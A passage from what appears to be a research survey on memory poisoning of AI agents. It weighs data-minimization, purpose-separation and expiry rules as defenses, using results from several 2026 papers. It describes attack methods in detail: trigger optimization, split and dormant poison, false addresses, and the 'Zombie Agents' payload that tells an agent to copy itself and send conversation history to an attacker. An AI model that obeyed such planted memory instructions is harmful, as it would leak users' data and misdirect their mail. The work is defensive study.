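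The system stores a memory only if its usefulness, $U$, is above 0.4 and its vulnerability, $V$, is below 0.6. An instruction has type 1.0 and an untrusted email has origin 0.2, so an instruction from such an email has a $V$ of 0.8 and is not stored. But contact information has type 0.1, so its $V$ can never exceed 0.1. The system therefore stores a false address that the model rates as essential, even if the address has a trust score of zero. It also stores an instruction from a client's email, which has origin 0.5, if the instruction's $U$ is above 0.4.

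The middle policy did only a little better than the usefulness question. Depending on the agent, it admitted between 70% and 84% of the poison on Gemini and at least 71% on GPT-5.4-mini. It made little difference on DeepSeek.

The strictest policy has seven scores, with high values meaning safe. The system rejects any memory whose vulnerability score is below 0.6, which is meant to catch content that could redirect communications, leak information or enable unauthorized actions. It then averages two scores, for sensitive data and source trust, into $C$, and four others, for contradiction, instructions, verifiability and future use, into $N$:

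$$F = 0.6C + 0.4N$$

The system rejects the memory if $F$ is below 0.4. Otherwise a second model checks whether the candidate has manipulated the first one.

This policy admitted about 15% of the poison on average on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, but 77% on Llama, apparently because the small model could not handle the longer checklist. The full defense also screens memories at retrieval and drops those that are irrelevant, contain directives, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With this screen, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded end to end on the three stronger models, and about 20% on Llama.

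Future usefulness accounts for only a tenth of $F$ and source trust for three tenths, so neither can reject a memory alone. An entry from a completely untrusted source still scores 0.7 if everything else about it looks safe. Only the vulnerability score and the second model can reject a memory on their own. The experiment did not test the scores separately, so it doesn't show whether source, harm or the second model was responsible for most of the improvement.

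In the simulated week with A-Mem, a system that stores linked notes, the policy lowered F1 scores (here measuring overlap with a reference answer) by at most 0.04 on the three stronger models compared with no defense. Llama's scores fell more. The test included changed plans, such as a moved client demonstration, but the examples in the paper all come from inside the company. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how often the policy would reject a genuine change of address from an outside contact.

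The attackers also knew nothing about AM-Sentry, whereas the search program in the Trojan Hippo experiments optimized its emails against each defense. The 15% therefore cannot be compared with the 5% that source rules achieved there, and an attacker who knew the checklist would probably do better.

### Attacks that survive selective storage

Two unrelated papers from 2026, both called *MemPoison*, examine how poison gets past a memory system that does not store everything. In Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), the poison has to get through fact extraction, as used in Mem0. Extraction wasn't designed as a defense, but it does stop older attacks. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against a personal assistant.

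| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable chunks, stored verbatim | 72% | 45% | 99% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 26% | 89% |
| LangMem | 2% | 3% | 83% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

Wang and colleagues found that extraction can break AgentPoison by dropping the trigger phrase as noise, storing the trigger and the harmful message as separate facts, or rewording the trigger so that later requests no longer match it.

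The paper's own attack joins the trigger and the message in one sentence that makes sense only as a whole, so the extractor keeps them together. Without this step, the attack on Mem0 never succeeded. The attack also makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organization, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they summarize.

The attack then adjusts the trigger so that the system retrieves the poison when the trigger appears and ignores it otherwise. Let $\tau$ be the trigger, $s_1, \dots, s_B$ a sample of texts, and $e_i$ the embedding of the sentence that joins $\tau$ to $s_i$. The search reduces two quantities:

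$$L_{\text{conc}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert e_i - \mu \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{iso}} = \frac{1}{BN}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\ \delta - \lVert e_i - c_n \rVert\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the $e_i$, the points $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the centers of clusters of harmless texts, and $\delta$ is a minimum distance. Reducing $L_{\text{conc}}$ pulls all texts with the trigger into a tight group, and reducing $L_{\text{iso}}$ pushes that group away from ordinary memories.

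The attack needed only one poisoned entry, which the system retrieved more than 95% of the time whether its memory held 1,000 harmless entries or 7,000. The amount of other material in memory made little difference, at least for an attack this optimized. In a system that forgets its less important entries, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless conversation.

Filtering out unnatural text did not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues discarded entries with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The strictest threshold cut the attack's success rate to 40%. But it also removed good memories, which lowered the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions to 71%, from 86% at the loosest threshold.

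Which model decided what to store made a large difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions and a separate memory system did the storing, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In the Hermes agent, where Claude also decided what to save, it stored the poison in 20% of cases and the attack succeeded in 12%. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the same Hermes agent, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and every time with three other models.

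Unlike the attacker in the contract example, the attacker in the main tests plants the poison by talking to the agent, as someone could in a workplace channel where everyone shares one assistant. A rule that stores only user messages would not help there, because the attacker is one of the users. The rule would also fail to stop the prefilled prompts that Microsoft found.

### Poison that looks harmless when it arrives

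The other *MemPoison* paper (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 cases with three forms of attack. Direct poison is one entry with a visible falsehood, such as a new server address that belongs to the attacker. Split poison spreads the falsehood over several entries that each look harmless. For example, one entry mentions that there are two servers, another says the new one is faster, and another gives its address. Dormant poison, such as an instruction to send a blind copy of the monthly financial report to an outside address, stays inactive until a particular task comes up.

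Gao and colleagues tested ten models with three kinds of memory. The table shows the average share of poisoned tests in which the agent gave the attacker's answer.

| Defense | All | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Lower retrieval scores for less trusted sources | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check before writing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
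| Language model judges each write | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and lower scores combined | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check removed almost all direct poison but missed more than a fifth of the split and dormant attacks. It examines each entry on arrival, when a fragment of a split attack contains nothing false to detect.

Lowering the scores of less trusted sources is a weak form of source control. The system still stores everything instead of refusing content from those sources, but an outside tool's result has to be a much better match than the user's own words to be retrieved. This helped against split poison, which needs several entries in the context at once, but did almost nothing against direct poison, which needs only one.

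The consistency check compares a new entry with trusted memories and calculates a risk:

$$r = \min(1,\ 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20w)$$

Here $a$ is the overlap in words, $s$ indicates a mismatch in details such as email addresses, and $w$ indicates words such as "update" or "replace". The system rejects the entry if $r$ exceeds 0.58. Suppose the assistant already has the colleague's real address as a trusted memory. An email asking it to update the address has a mismatch and an update word, which together add 0.55 to $r$, so an overlap of 7% is enough for rejection. The system would almost certainly reject the new address whether it was false or true, because nothing in the formula distinguishes the two.

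On tasks without poison, accuracy stayed near 94% under most of these defenses. But this is only weak evidence that the defenses keep genuine updates, because the consistency check and the novelty filter accept the harmless background entries without checking them.

Gao and colleagues also ran a control that refused every new entry, true or false. The agent gave the attacker's answer in only 3.7% of cases, but its accuracy was 2.2% on separate tasks that depended on a legitimate update. Storing nothing new keeps poison out, but it also blocks the legitimate updates that a changeable memory is meant to hold.

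### Are the effective rules data minimization?

Under minimization, what gets stored depends on what the purpose requires, while under a source rule it depends on where the data came from, so the two often lead to different decisions. If a colleague announces a real new address by email and the assistant needs it to send mail, the assistant can keep the address under minimization but not under a strict source rule. If the user mentions a medical condition while asking for help with a spreadsheet, the remark is kept under a rule that stores all user messages but dropped under minimization.

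A defense can keep poison out of memory without minimizing personal data. The user-message rule in the Trojan Hippo experiments keeps out the attacker's email, but the messages it stores include the user's savings, diagnoses and legal disputes, which is the information the attacker wants. Information-flow control minimizes even less, since it stores everything and adds a label to each entry. Both defenses protect the integrity of the store, so they fit better under the GDPR's security principle than under minimization.

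A privacy officer could object that necessity depends on how the organization defines the purpose. If a session's only purpose is to summarize the inbox, minimization requires storing nothing from the emails in long-term memory. This argument is sound, and for assistants with narrow tasks it would make the session-based source rule a form of minimization. It doesn't work for an assistant that must also keep contacts up to date, because that purpose makes new addresses from email necessary. Nor does it explain why the assistant may save an address that the user types but not the same address from an email, when both serve the purpose equally well.

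AM-Sentry's strictest policy lies between the two. Its scores for future use and sensitive data resemble minimization and together make up four tenths of $F$. But asking only about usefulness, the purest form of minimization in these experiments, let in most of the poison on every model except Llama, which blocked good memories along with the bad.

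## Does limiting memory by purpose contain poison?

Purpose limitation acts mainly on the retrieve step of the chain. For example, an address from an email about hiring would stay out of a session about a supplier contract. This can confine poison to one part of an agent's work, but it does little when the poison arrives in the part the attacker is targeting.

### Turning a legal purpose into a technical rule

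The simplest way to limit memory by purpose is to give each user, project or task a separate store, so that a session can search only its own store. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, keeps memory private by default. Agents share it only through an explicit list, a workspace tied to one task, or an export that a person approves.

A developer can instead keep one store, tag each entry and check the tags at retrieval. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a language model describes each memory's subject, type and reliability, and fixed rules then determine for each request whether the memory can be used. A developer can also restrict what a task saves to memory, for example by saving the answer to a question but not the message that contained it.

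Checking tags at retrieval is an old idea in database research, going back to Hippocratic databases. Role-based access control considers only the requester's role. Purpose-based access control, as Lahjouji and Colaco explain, also compares the request's declared purpose with the purpose for which the organization collected the data. They describe a system that does this across a whole data warehouse by automatically generating views that mask any data the declared purpose doesn't cover. They argue that the same policy should apply to an agent that writes its own queries.

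*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies such checks to what an agent retrieves. Agent $g$, working for user $u$ in context $c$, may read item $d$ only if:

$$\kappa(d) \le C_p \;\land\; u \in \text{ACL}(d) \;\land\; \text{scope}(d) \cap \Theta_p(g) \neq \emptyset \;\land\; \text{purpose}(c) \in \text{Purpose}_p$$

The item's confidentiality class $\kappa(d)$ must not exceed the maximum $C_p$ that the policy $p$ allows, and the user must be on the item's access list. The item's business scope must overlap with the scope $\Theta_p(g)$ allowed to the agent, and the request must have a permitted purpose. A corresponding rule for writing to memory also depends on who owns the entry and how long it may be kept.

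The false address would pass all of these checks. It is not confidential, the employee may see it, and both the entry and the request concern correspondence. The formula includes no test of who supplied the content or whether it is true, because such rules exist to stop the misuse of legitimate data.

Few agents seem to have even the simplest form of separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate policy for isolating tasks in the agents it examined, although summarizing a long context sometimes separated tasks by accident. Researchers have begun to propose separation as a defense. *ZoneClaw* (2026), for example, divides the memory of OpenClaw-style agents into zones to mitigate persistent attacks.

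### Purpose IR: what an agent may use and what it may keep

*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed method for restricting what a task leaves behind. In its example, a user asks an agent, "Do I have a meeting reminder?" The agent reads a notification that contains the sender's name, the time, an office location and a phone number. All of these details can help the agent answer, so a filter based on relevance to the task would keep them all. The user asked only for a yes or no, so Purpose IR lets the agent use the details as evidence but save only the answer.

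"IR" stands for intermediate representation, a compiler's term for a form between the original text and the program that runs. The method has four steps:

1. **Compile.** A small language model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and proposes which facts the task needs. Ordinary code turns the proposal into a short program that lists the facts to find, how to combine them and which results the agent may save.
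2. **Bind.** Software looks for each fact in the data and checks its type. A meeting link, for example, must be exactly one web address. If two equally good candidates conflict, the software returns neither.
3. **Interpret.** The program combines the facts. From this step on, it works only with the checked values and cannot reopen the original message.
4. **Release.** The software builds the saved state from scratch, using only the results that the program marks for release.

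The researchers prove a property they call purpose noninterference. Let $C_\ell(O)$ be the value that the program finds for fact $\ell$ in the data $O$, and let $A(O)$ be the factual content it saves. Then:

$$C_\ell(O_1) = C_\ell(O_2) \ \text{ for every fact } \ell \text{ behind a released result} \;\Longrightarrow\; A(O_1) = A(O_2)$$

If two messages give the same answers to the questions the task depends on, they leave the same facts in memory, even if they differ in other ways. The proof assumes that the binding step finds the right values, and it doesn't guarantee that the program captures what the user meant.

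The main experiment used 1,200 cases, divided equally among three agent frameworks. For each case, the researchers checked whether the saved state left out everything the request did not authorize (privacy) and whether it kept what later steps needed (task success).

| Method | Privacy | Task success | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
| Presidio, which removes recognizable personal data | 26.0% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
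| Small model filters the state using the request | 96.2% | 26.5% | 25.3% |
| Fides, a form of information-flow control | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The release step provided most of the privacy. Without it, privacy fell to 34.9% and the average saved state grew from 203 to 679 bytes. A flat list of permitted fields did as well as the elaborate program structure on this benchmark, because none of the tasks required combining several facts. On 300 separate tasks that did require this, the small model's proposals led to a correct program in 194 cases, and a larger model's in 288.

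The researchers also tested the methods on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent takes an action that could disclose private information. With Purpose IR, 77.3% of the actions were both private and helpful, compared with 66.9% for the next best method. Fides disclosed less but was helpful in only 37.3% of cases.

All of these experiments measured unauthorized retention or disclosure. None included memory poisoning or prompt injection, so the 99.6% figure does not measure protection against an attacker.

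The design should nevertheless stop some attacks. If the notification contains a hidden order to forward all mail, the answer to the user's question doesn't change, so by the noninterference property the saved facts don't change either. An attacker also can't change what the program permits, because the model that proposes it never reads the notification.

A false value of the right type would pass the type check, which confirms only that the value is, for example, an email address. If the employee asks the assistant to find the colleague's new email address, the program looks for one address, finds the attacker's and saves it. Purpose IR also leaves provenance out of the saved facts by default, so a later session might have no record that the address came from an email.

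The outcome is less clear if the employee asks only for a summary of the inbox. Nobody requested an address, so the program should not save one. But Purpose IR works with a fixed list of facts and a few operations, such as checking whether something exists, counting, and extracting a value. An open-ended summary is hard to express with those facts and operations.

### How far poison traveled in MemoryDojo

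*MemoryDojo* offers the best evidence on whether poison from one kind of work affects another. In 31 of its trajectories, the agent switches between office work, travel, banking and Slack for up to 60 sessions, with a single memory for all four. The researchers ran each trajectory with four attack objectives, one per domain, such as sending $10 to the attacker's account for banking. They planted the poison in the first session, whatever its domain.

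In the table, "inside" means later tasks in the domain the attack targets, and "outside" means later tasks in the other three domains. A transfer to the attacker during a Slack task would count as outside.

| Memory system | Poison retrieved: inside / outside | Objective carried out once retrieved: inside / outside | Objective carried out, all later tasks: inside / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 82.0% / 66.0% | 27.3% / 5.4% | 22.3% / 3.5% |
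| Graphiti | 30.1% / 7.6% | 36.4% / 0% | 10.9% / 0% |
| Letta | 57.8% / 55.0% | 65.9% / 11.6% | 38.1% / 6.4% |
| Mem0 | 45.2% / 35.6% | 38.9% / 7.6% | 17.6% / 2.7% |
| Memora | 84.0% / 71.2% | 28.6% / 4.5% | 24.0% / 3.2% |

Four of the five systems retrieved the poison almost as readily for unrelated tasks as for related ones, but the agent usually ignored it in unrelated tasks. The researchers suggest this was because the poison was less relevant there. With one shared memory, containment therefore depended mostly on the model's judgment. With separate stores, it would not, because a session in another domain would have no poison to retrieve.

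MemoryDojo did not test separation as a defense, but its results allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that giving each domain its own store blocks all retrieval across domains and changes nothing else. The amount of protection then depends on where the attacker plants the poison.

If the poison is planted in the domain it targets, separation prevents only the outside effects. Each later task is inside for one of the four objectives and outside for the other three, so outside tasks have a weight of three quarters. For A-MEM, their share of all the tasks in which the attacker succeeded is:

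$$\frac{0.75 \times 3.54}{0.25 \times 22.34 + 0.75 \times 3.54} = \frac{2.66}{8.24} \approx 32\%$$

The share is zero for Graphiti and between 29% and 33% for the other three systems. Separation would thus prevent about a third of the harmful tasks at best. (This assumes that poison behaves the same wherever it is planted. In the experiment, the first session matched the target domain in only a quarter of the runs.)

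The benefit is much smaller when the attacker needs only one success, as with the contract. With Memora, the attacker succeeded at least once in 60.5% of runs, or in 57.3% when counting only inside tasks. In the other systems, the difference was less than one percentage point, because nearly every run with a success on an outside task also had one on an inside task.

An attacker who wants a contract will write about the contract, so the poison will probably be stored where contract tasks can find it. Separation looks far better against a careless attacker who plants the poison at random. An order to transfer money could then end up in the Slack store, where no banking task would find it. If a quarter of later tasks share the poison's store and the harmful tasks are spread evenly, separation would prevent about three quarters of the harmful tasks.

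Splitting a memory could also make poison more likely to be retrieved from the store that holds it. The researchers repeated the 31 trajectories after filling the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. In A-MEM, the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved poison fell from 70.0% to 38.0%, and the share in which it carried out the objective fell from 8.2% to 4.7%. They attribute the decline to greater competition in retrieval, and smaller stores would reduce that competition. This effect is not included in the estimate above.

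### The false address under three designs

Suppose the employee and the colleague work together on two projects, hiring and a supplier contract. The assistant stores the false address from the attacker's email.

With one shared memory, any later message meant for the colleague may go to the attacker, including the contract and interview notes about job candidates.

With one store per project, the result depends on which project the assistant is working on when it reads the email. If it is working on hiring, the false address stays in the hiring store. The assistant may still send the interview notes to that address, but it sends the contract to the address in the contract project's store. If it is working on the contract, it sends the contract to the attacker, just as it would with a shared memory. The attacker can make this more likely by mentioning the contract in the subject line.

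An inbox also doesn't divide neatly by project. If the employee asks for a summary of the whole inbox, the system has to decide which store receives the new address. Copying it to every project that involves the colleague would undo the separation.

The third design adds a source tag to each entry and limits what the agent may do with it. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) has a rule of this kind. A request $q$ may use an entry $x$ only if:

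$$\lambda(x) \ge u(q) \;\land\; \big(u(q) = \text{description} \;\lor\; t(q) \in s(x)\big)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the entry's level of authority, $u(q)$ is the level the request needs, $s(x)$ is the set of parties for whom the entry has authority, and $t(q)$ is the party the request concerns. The agent may describe content from any source, but any stronger use requires enough authority for the right party. For example, the agent may report what a web page claims, but may not adopt the claim as the user's preference. The same check applies when the agent passes an identifier from memory to a tool.

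If the developer treats choosing a recipient as a stronger use of a memory than describing it, the assistant can mention that an email announced a new address but can't send the contract there until the employee confirms the address. SAFE-Mem also compares entries that contradict each other. If the employee supplied the old address, that address has more authority, so the system keeps it and marks the new one as contested.

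| Event | One shared memory | One store per project | One store per project, with source tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the email during hiring work, then sends the contract | Goes to the attacker | Goes to the colleague | Goes to the colleague |
| Assistant reads the email during contract work, then sends the contract | Goes to the attacker | Goes to the attacker | Waits for the employee to confirm |
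| Assistant reads the email during hiring work, then sends interview notes | Goes to the attacker | Goes to the attacker | Waits for the employee to confirm |
| Colleague really changes address and announces it once | Updated everywhere | Updated in one project | Employee must confirm, perhaps in each project |

When the email and the contract belong to the same project, the protection comes from the source tag, which would work equally well in one shared memory. Separation helps if the tag is wrong. For example, the prefilled prompts that Microsoft found would probably give the attacker's text the user's authority, but separate stores would still confine it to one project. Lahjouji and Colaco name both memory scoping and provenance as countermeasures to poisoning.

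### When the purpose is "personal assistance"

Separation by purpose is only as strict as the definition of the purpose. If an employer defines it as "personal assistance", hiring, contracts and travel all fall under it, and a purpose check lets every entry into every session. The broad purposes that worry the ICO for privacy reasons would also let poisoned entries reach all of those sessions.

In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) observe that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". They propose tying data minimization to the task the user authorized. For an inbox summary, this would probably rule out updating contacts. But they acknowledge that it is hard to determine what data a task requires when the user describes it in everyday language.

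A purpose can also specify whom the agent may contact. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends checking each candidate memory against what the agent is authorized to do, including which endpoints it may contact. If the contract project had a list of approved recipients, the false address would fail this check, but so would a genuine new address until someone added it.

If each task has its own purpose, little memory remains. In one of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, a user mentions being vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in the next session. Under the strictest setting, the assistant discards the first session when it ends. This would remove any poison from that session, but it also removes the information about the user's diet.

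### Memory shared among agents or people

Agents that work on the same project have the same purpose, so a purpose check would let poison pass between them. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) therefore checks provenance as well as scope, when an agent writes or retrieves a memory and when another agent reuses it.

People who share a project are in the same position. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that a shared project can have up to 100 collaborators on some plans, and that ChatGPT can draw on all the chats and files in the project but not on members' memories from outside it. If one member uploads a poisoned file, the project boundary should keep the poison out of the others' private memories, but ChatGPT can use the file when answering any of them. On personal plans, the owner can also let anyone with the link join, so an attacker who obtained the link could add poison directly.

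### How ChatGPT and Claude separate projects

Private ChatGPT projects are not fully separate by default. On most plans, chats in a project can draw on conversations outside it, and chats outside can draw on those in the project. Enterprise and Edu plans keep a project's chats within the project but still let them use the user's saved memories. A "project-only" setting blocks both kinds of sharing, but the user has to choose it for each project, and it makes the ChatGPT Work feature unavailable in that project.

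According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each Claude project has its own memory, which Claude combines with the user's memory from chats outside projects but not with the memory of other projects. New project memories can also appear in outside chats. To separate a project completely, the user must turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page. A version of Anthropic's article from before September 9, 2026 described project memory as separate from both other projects and outside chats, so the default has since become more open.

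| Setting | From a project to outside chats | From outside chats into a project | Directly from another project |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT default, most plans | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the other project is project-only |
| ChatGPT default, Enterprise and Edu | Past chats do not pass | Saved memories pass, past chats do not | Past chats do not pass |
| ChatGPT, project-only | No | No | No |
| Claude default, with memory on | Yes | Yes | No |
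| Claude, "Use account memory" off | No | No | No |

Claude's default could let false information pass indirectly between projects. A false address from the hiring project could appear in a chat outside the project, where Claude might save it again in the user's general memory. The contract project could then use it. The providers' pages include no tests of such an attack.

Even complete separation does not stop email from entering a project. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among possible sources of memory, and users can open connected apps in project chats. Project memory in ChatGPT also has no list of entries users can inspect, so an employee who suspected it held a false address would have to find the source chat and delete or move that chat.

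## Do expiry and deletion remove poison?

Storage limitation acts on the survive step of the chain. In the contract example, a 30-day limit would delete the false address five days before the employee sends the contract. The limit fails if the employee writes to the colleague before the 30 days are up, if something restarts the 30-day count, or if the assistant has copied the address into another entry.

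A search on December 5, 2026 found no experiment that compared the same poisoning attack with and without an expiry rule. The available evidence is indirect. Some experiments followed poison over many sessions, and others tested how completely agents delete what they are supposed to forget.

### Expiry, decay and deletion

With fixed expiry, the system deletes each entry a set number of days after storing it. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Agent's Memory Needs a Garbage Collector* (2026) calls this a useful backstop because a poisoned entry cannot stay in memory past the limit. But a fixed limit applies whether or not an entry is still true. In the post's example, a 30-day limit deletes a correct fact about a company's deployment process and keeps a three-week-old fact that became wrong yesterday.

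Some systems restart an entry's expiry countdown whenever the agent uses it. This preserves useful entries, but also any poison the agent retrieves often.

Gradual decay lowers an entry's weight over time, often along the curve $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the time since the last use and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. At a rate of 0.1 per day, the weight falls to about half after a week and to 5% after 30 days. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a decayed record stays in the store instead of being deleted, so the right query can still retrieve it. For example, a request for the colleague's address can retrieve the record.

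All three rules can make the outcome worse in the contract example. The assistant probably learned the real address before the false one, so a rule based only on age removes or downgrades the real address first. The attacker's address may then be the only one left for a while.

Deletion on request doesn't have this problem, but someone must first notice that an entry is wrong.

The session summaries in Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents could last up to 365 days before expiring. Expiry settings may also not work as expected. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for memory commands and tests it on five storage systems. Its connector for Cognee, one of the five, could not delete records by age because Cognee did not give each record a stable identifier that the connector could use. In the connectors for Cognee, Mem0 and Letta, a blank expiry policy matched every record, so a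 configuration mistake could erase the whole memory.

### Will the trigger or the deadline come first?

A simple model shows how much a fixed limit could help. It is an illustration and does not come from measurements. Suppose the requests that would trigger the poison arrive at random, at an average rate of $r$ per day, and the system deletes the poison after $T$ days. The chance that no trigger arrives in time is $e^{-rT}$, so the chance that the attack gets its opportunity is:

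$$P = 1 - e^{-rT}$$

With one trigger every 30 days on average, $r$ is 1/30. A 7-day limit gives $1 - e^{-7/30}$, or about 21%, and a 30-day limit gives $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%.

| Average time between triggers | 7-day limit | 30-day limit | 365-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 21% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| One year | 2% | 8% | 63% |

A limit therefore helps most against poison triggered by a rare event, such as an annual tax return, and does little against a false address for someone the employee writes to every week. If only half of the triggers lead to harm, $r$ is effectively halved, and the 63% in the middle of the table falls to 39%.

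Triggers don't always arrive at random, however. An attacker who knows when the parties will sign the contract can send the false address a few days earlier. Otherwise, the attacker can send a new email each time the old entry is due to expire.

Renewal changes the result considerably. Suppose the agent also retrieves the poison for harmless requests at a rate of $u$ per day, and each retrieval restarts the countdown. For example, the employee might ask for the colleague's job title, and the assistant might load the whole contact entry. A retrieval of either kind arrives before the deadline with probability $p = 1 - e^{-(r+u)T}$. It is harmful with probability $r/(r+u)$, and otherwise the countdown starts again. The chance of harm therefore satisfies:

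$$P = p\left(\frac{r}{r+u} + \frac{u}{r+u}P\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{r\,p}{r + u\,(1-p)}$$

With an average of one harmful trigger a month and one harmless retrieval a week, the attack now gets through 97% of the time under the 30-day limit, up from 63%. Under the 7-day limit, the rate rises from 21% to 32%.

Copying can have the same effect. If the assistant includes the false address in a project summary on day 25 and the summary has its own 30-day limit, the address remains stored until day 55 and is still there when the contract goes out on day 35. A developer could prevent this by giving each derived entry the earliest deadline among its sources, but the system would then need to record each entry's sources.

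The email itself also stays in the inbox after the memory has expired, unless someone deletes it. The next time the assistant searches old messages, it may store the address again and restart the expiry period.

### Does poison lose influence over time?

*MemoryDojo* tracked poison for up to 60 sessions after one poisoned tool result. In A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's objective in a smaller share of tasks after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten. Most of these systems also retrieved the poison less often in later sessions. No entry had expired, so the decline came from other causes, such as competition from newer entries.

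Letta kept retrieving the poison in more than half of sessions, and the agent carried out the objective in about 15% of tasks throughout. Letta includes its core memory in every session, so an entry there still reaches the agent as newer memories accumulate. But when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations before the poisoning, Letta retrieved the poison in only 8% of later sessions, and the agent never carried out the objective. The existing memories may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory.

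These results are only a rough guide to aging. The last group of sessions includes only the six trajectories with 40 or more sessions, because the other 25 had already ended. The distances are also measured in sessions, and 30 sessions could span a day or a year. In the Trojan Hippo experiments, too, attack success did not fall steadily over 100 harmless sessions.

Two smaller experiments suggest that the type of poison and the memory design matter. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) planted content in a conversation with Llama-3.1-8B and checked its effect at the start and after ten unrelated turns, with ten trials per type. The model always rejected the claim that Lyon is the capital of France. An instruction to sign off in a certain style worked in nine of ten trials at the start and in one after ten turns. A planted preference worked in every trial at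 both points, because the model had no knowledge that contradicted it. The same would be true of the colleague's false address.

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) compared attacks with zero, three or six turns between the injection and the test. One memory system retrieved the poison almost every time at all three distances. In the other, the attack succeeded 65% of the time at zero turns, 45% at three and 75% at six. The paper concludes that defenders cannot rely on aging and should filter content before storing it. Six turns are too few to show whether an expiry limit of several weeks would help, but the result is a reason not to assume that older entries are safer.

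### Poison in new and rewritten entries

*MemoryDojo* also distinguishes the entries that first contained the poison from those it later spread to. For example, if an agent follows a planted order to send money, the record of that payment enters memory as part of an ordinary session, and the system may later retrieve it as a precedent.

The poison propagated in all five systems. The table covers the same-domain tests with optimized passages and includes only sessions in which the system retrieved poison. The last column gives the share of sessions with at least one copy when the researchers used the plain passage instead.

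| Memory system | Original only | Copy only | Both | Any copy | Any copy, plain passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37.2% | 13.3% | 49.6% | 62.8% | 39.7% |
| Graphiti | 62.7% | 17.5% | 19.8% | 37.3% | 18.2% |
| Letta | 46.5% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 53.5% | 22.7% |
| Mem0 | 53.9% | 4.3% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 21.9% |
| Memora | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% | 52.3% | 37.7% |

If the original entries had been removed just before each of these retrievals, the agent would still have received poison in 37% to 63% of the sessions, depending on the system. Removing them earlier would lower these percentages, because some copies arise only when the agent retrieves the original and acts on it.

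Real systems could spread poison faster than this. *MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved memories out of the saved session record to avoid recopying old entries, so poison in the benchmark can spread only through what the agent wrote, did or received from its tools. A product that saves the full context would also save every poisoned entry it had loaded.

### Zombie Agents: entries that renew themselves

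An attacker can also write poison that restarts its own expiry period. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) planted a payload on a web page that the agent read during an ordinary task. In the payload, they instructed the agent to save the instructions, revisit the attacker's page at every step, and send the conversation history to another address. Each visit put the payload back into the agent's context.

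The researchers first tested an agent with a sliding window, a memory of fixed size that drops its oldest text as new text arrives. This is a form of expiry with a limit in words instead of days. They exposed the agent to the page in three rounds of tasks, then gave it 20 rounds of unrelated ones. Ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled, but the self-renewing payload was still there in every round.

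The second agent searched a database of 3,000 entries. The system might store the payload but never retrieve it, so the researchers wrapped it in sentences on many common subjects. After 300 rounds of exposure, the database held about 240 copies of the payload, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the system retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 of them were malicious. A cleanup that deleted 95% of the 240 copies would still leave about 12.

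The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. Yang and colleagues do not consider storing reflections or lessons instead of raw history a sufficient defense, because a poisoned lesson that survives can become a permanent rule.

A fixed deadline for each entry would not stop this attack, because every copy would have its own deadline. Blocking the attacker's website would stop the repeated visits, but not the copies already in memory. The false address is less persistent because it contains no instruction to copy itself and spreads only if the assistant has a reason to reuse it.

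### FSFM and other tests of forgetting

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, make the boldest security claim for forgetting, a "100% elimination of security risks". FSFM limits memory to 70% of its full size and deletes the entries with the lowest importance scores. Each score combines the quality of the content ($Q$), its business value ($B$), its relevance over time ($R$) and a security penalty ($S$):

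$$\text{score} = 0.4Q + 0.3B + 0.2R + 0.1S$$

Quality and business value each range from 0 to 3. $R$ decays with time but increases with use. The penalty is −2 for sensitive content and −10 for dangerous content.

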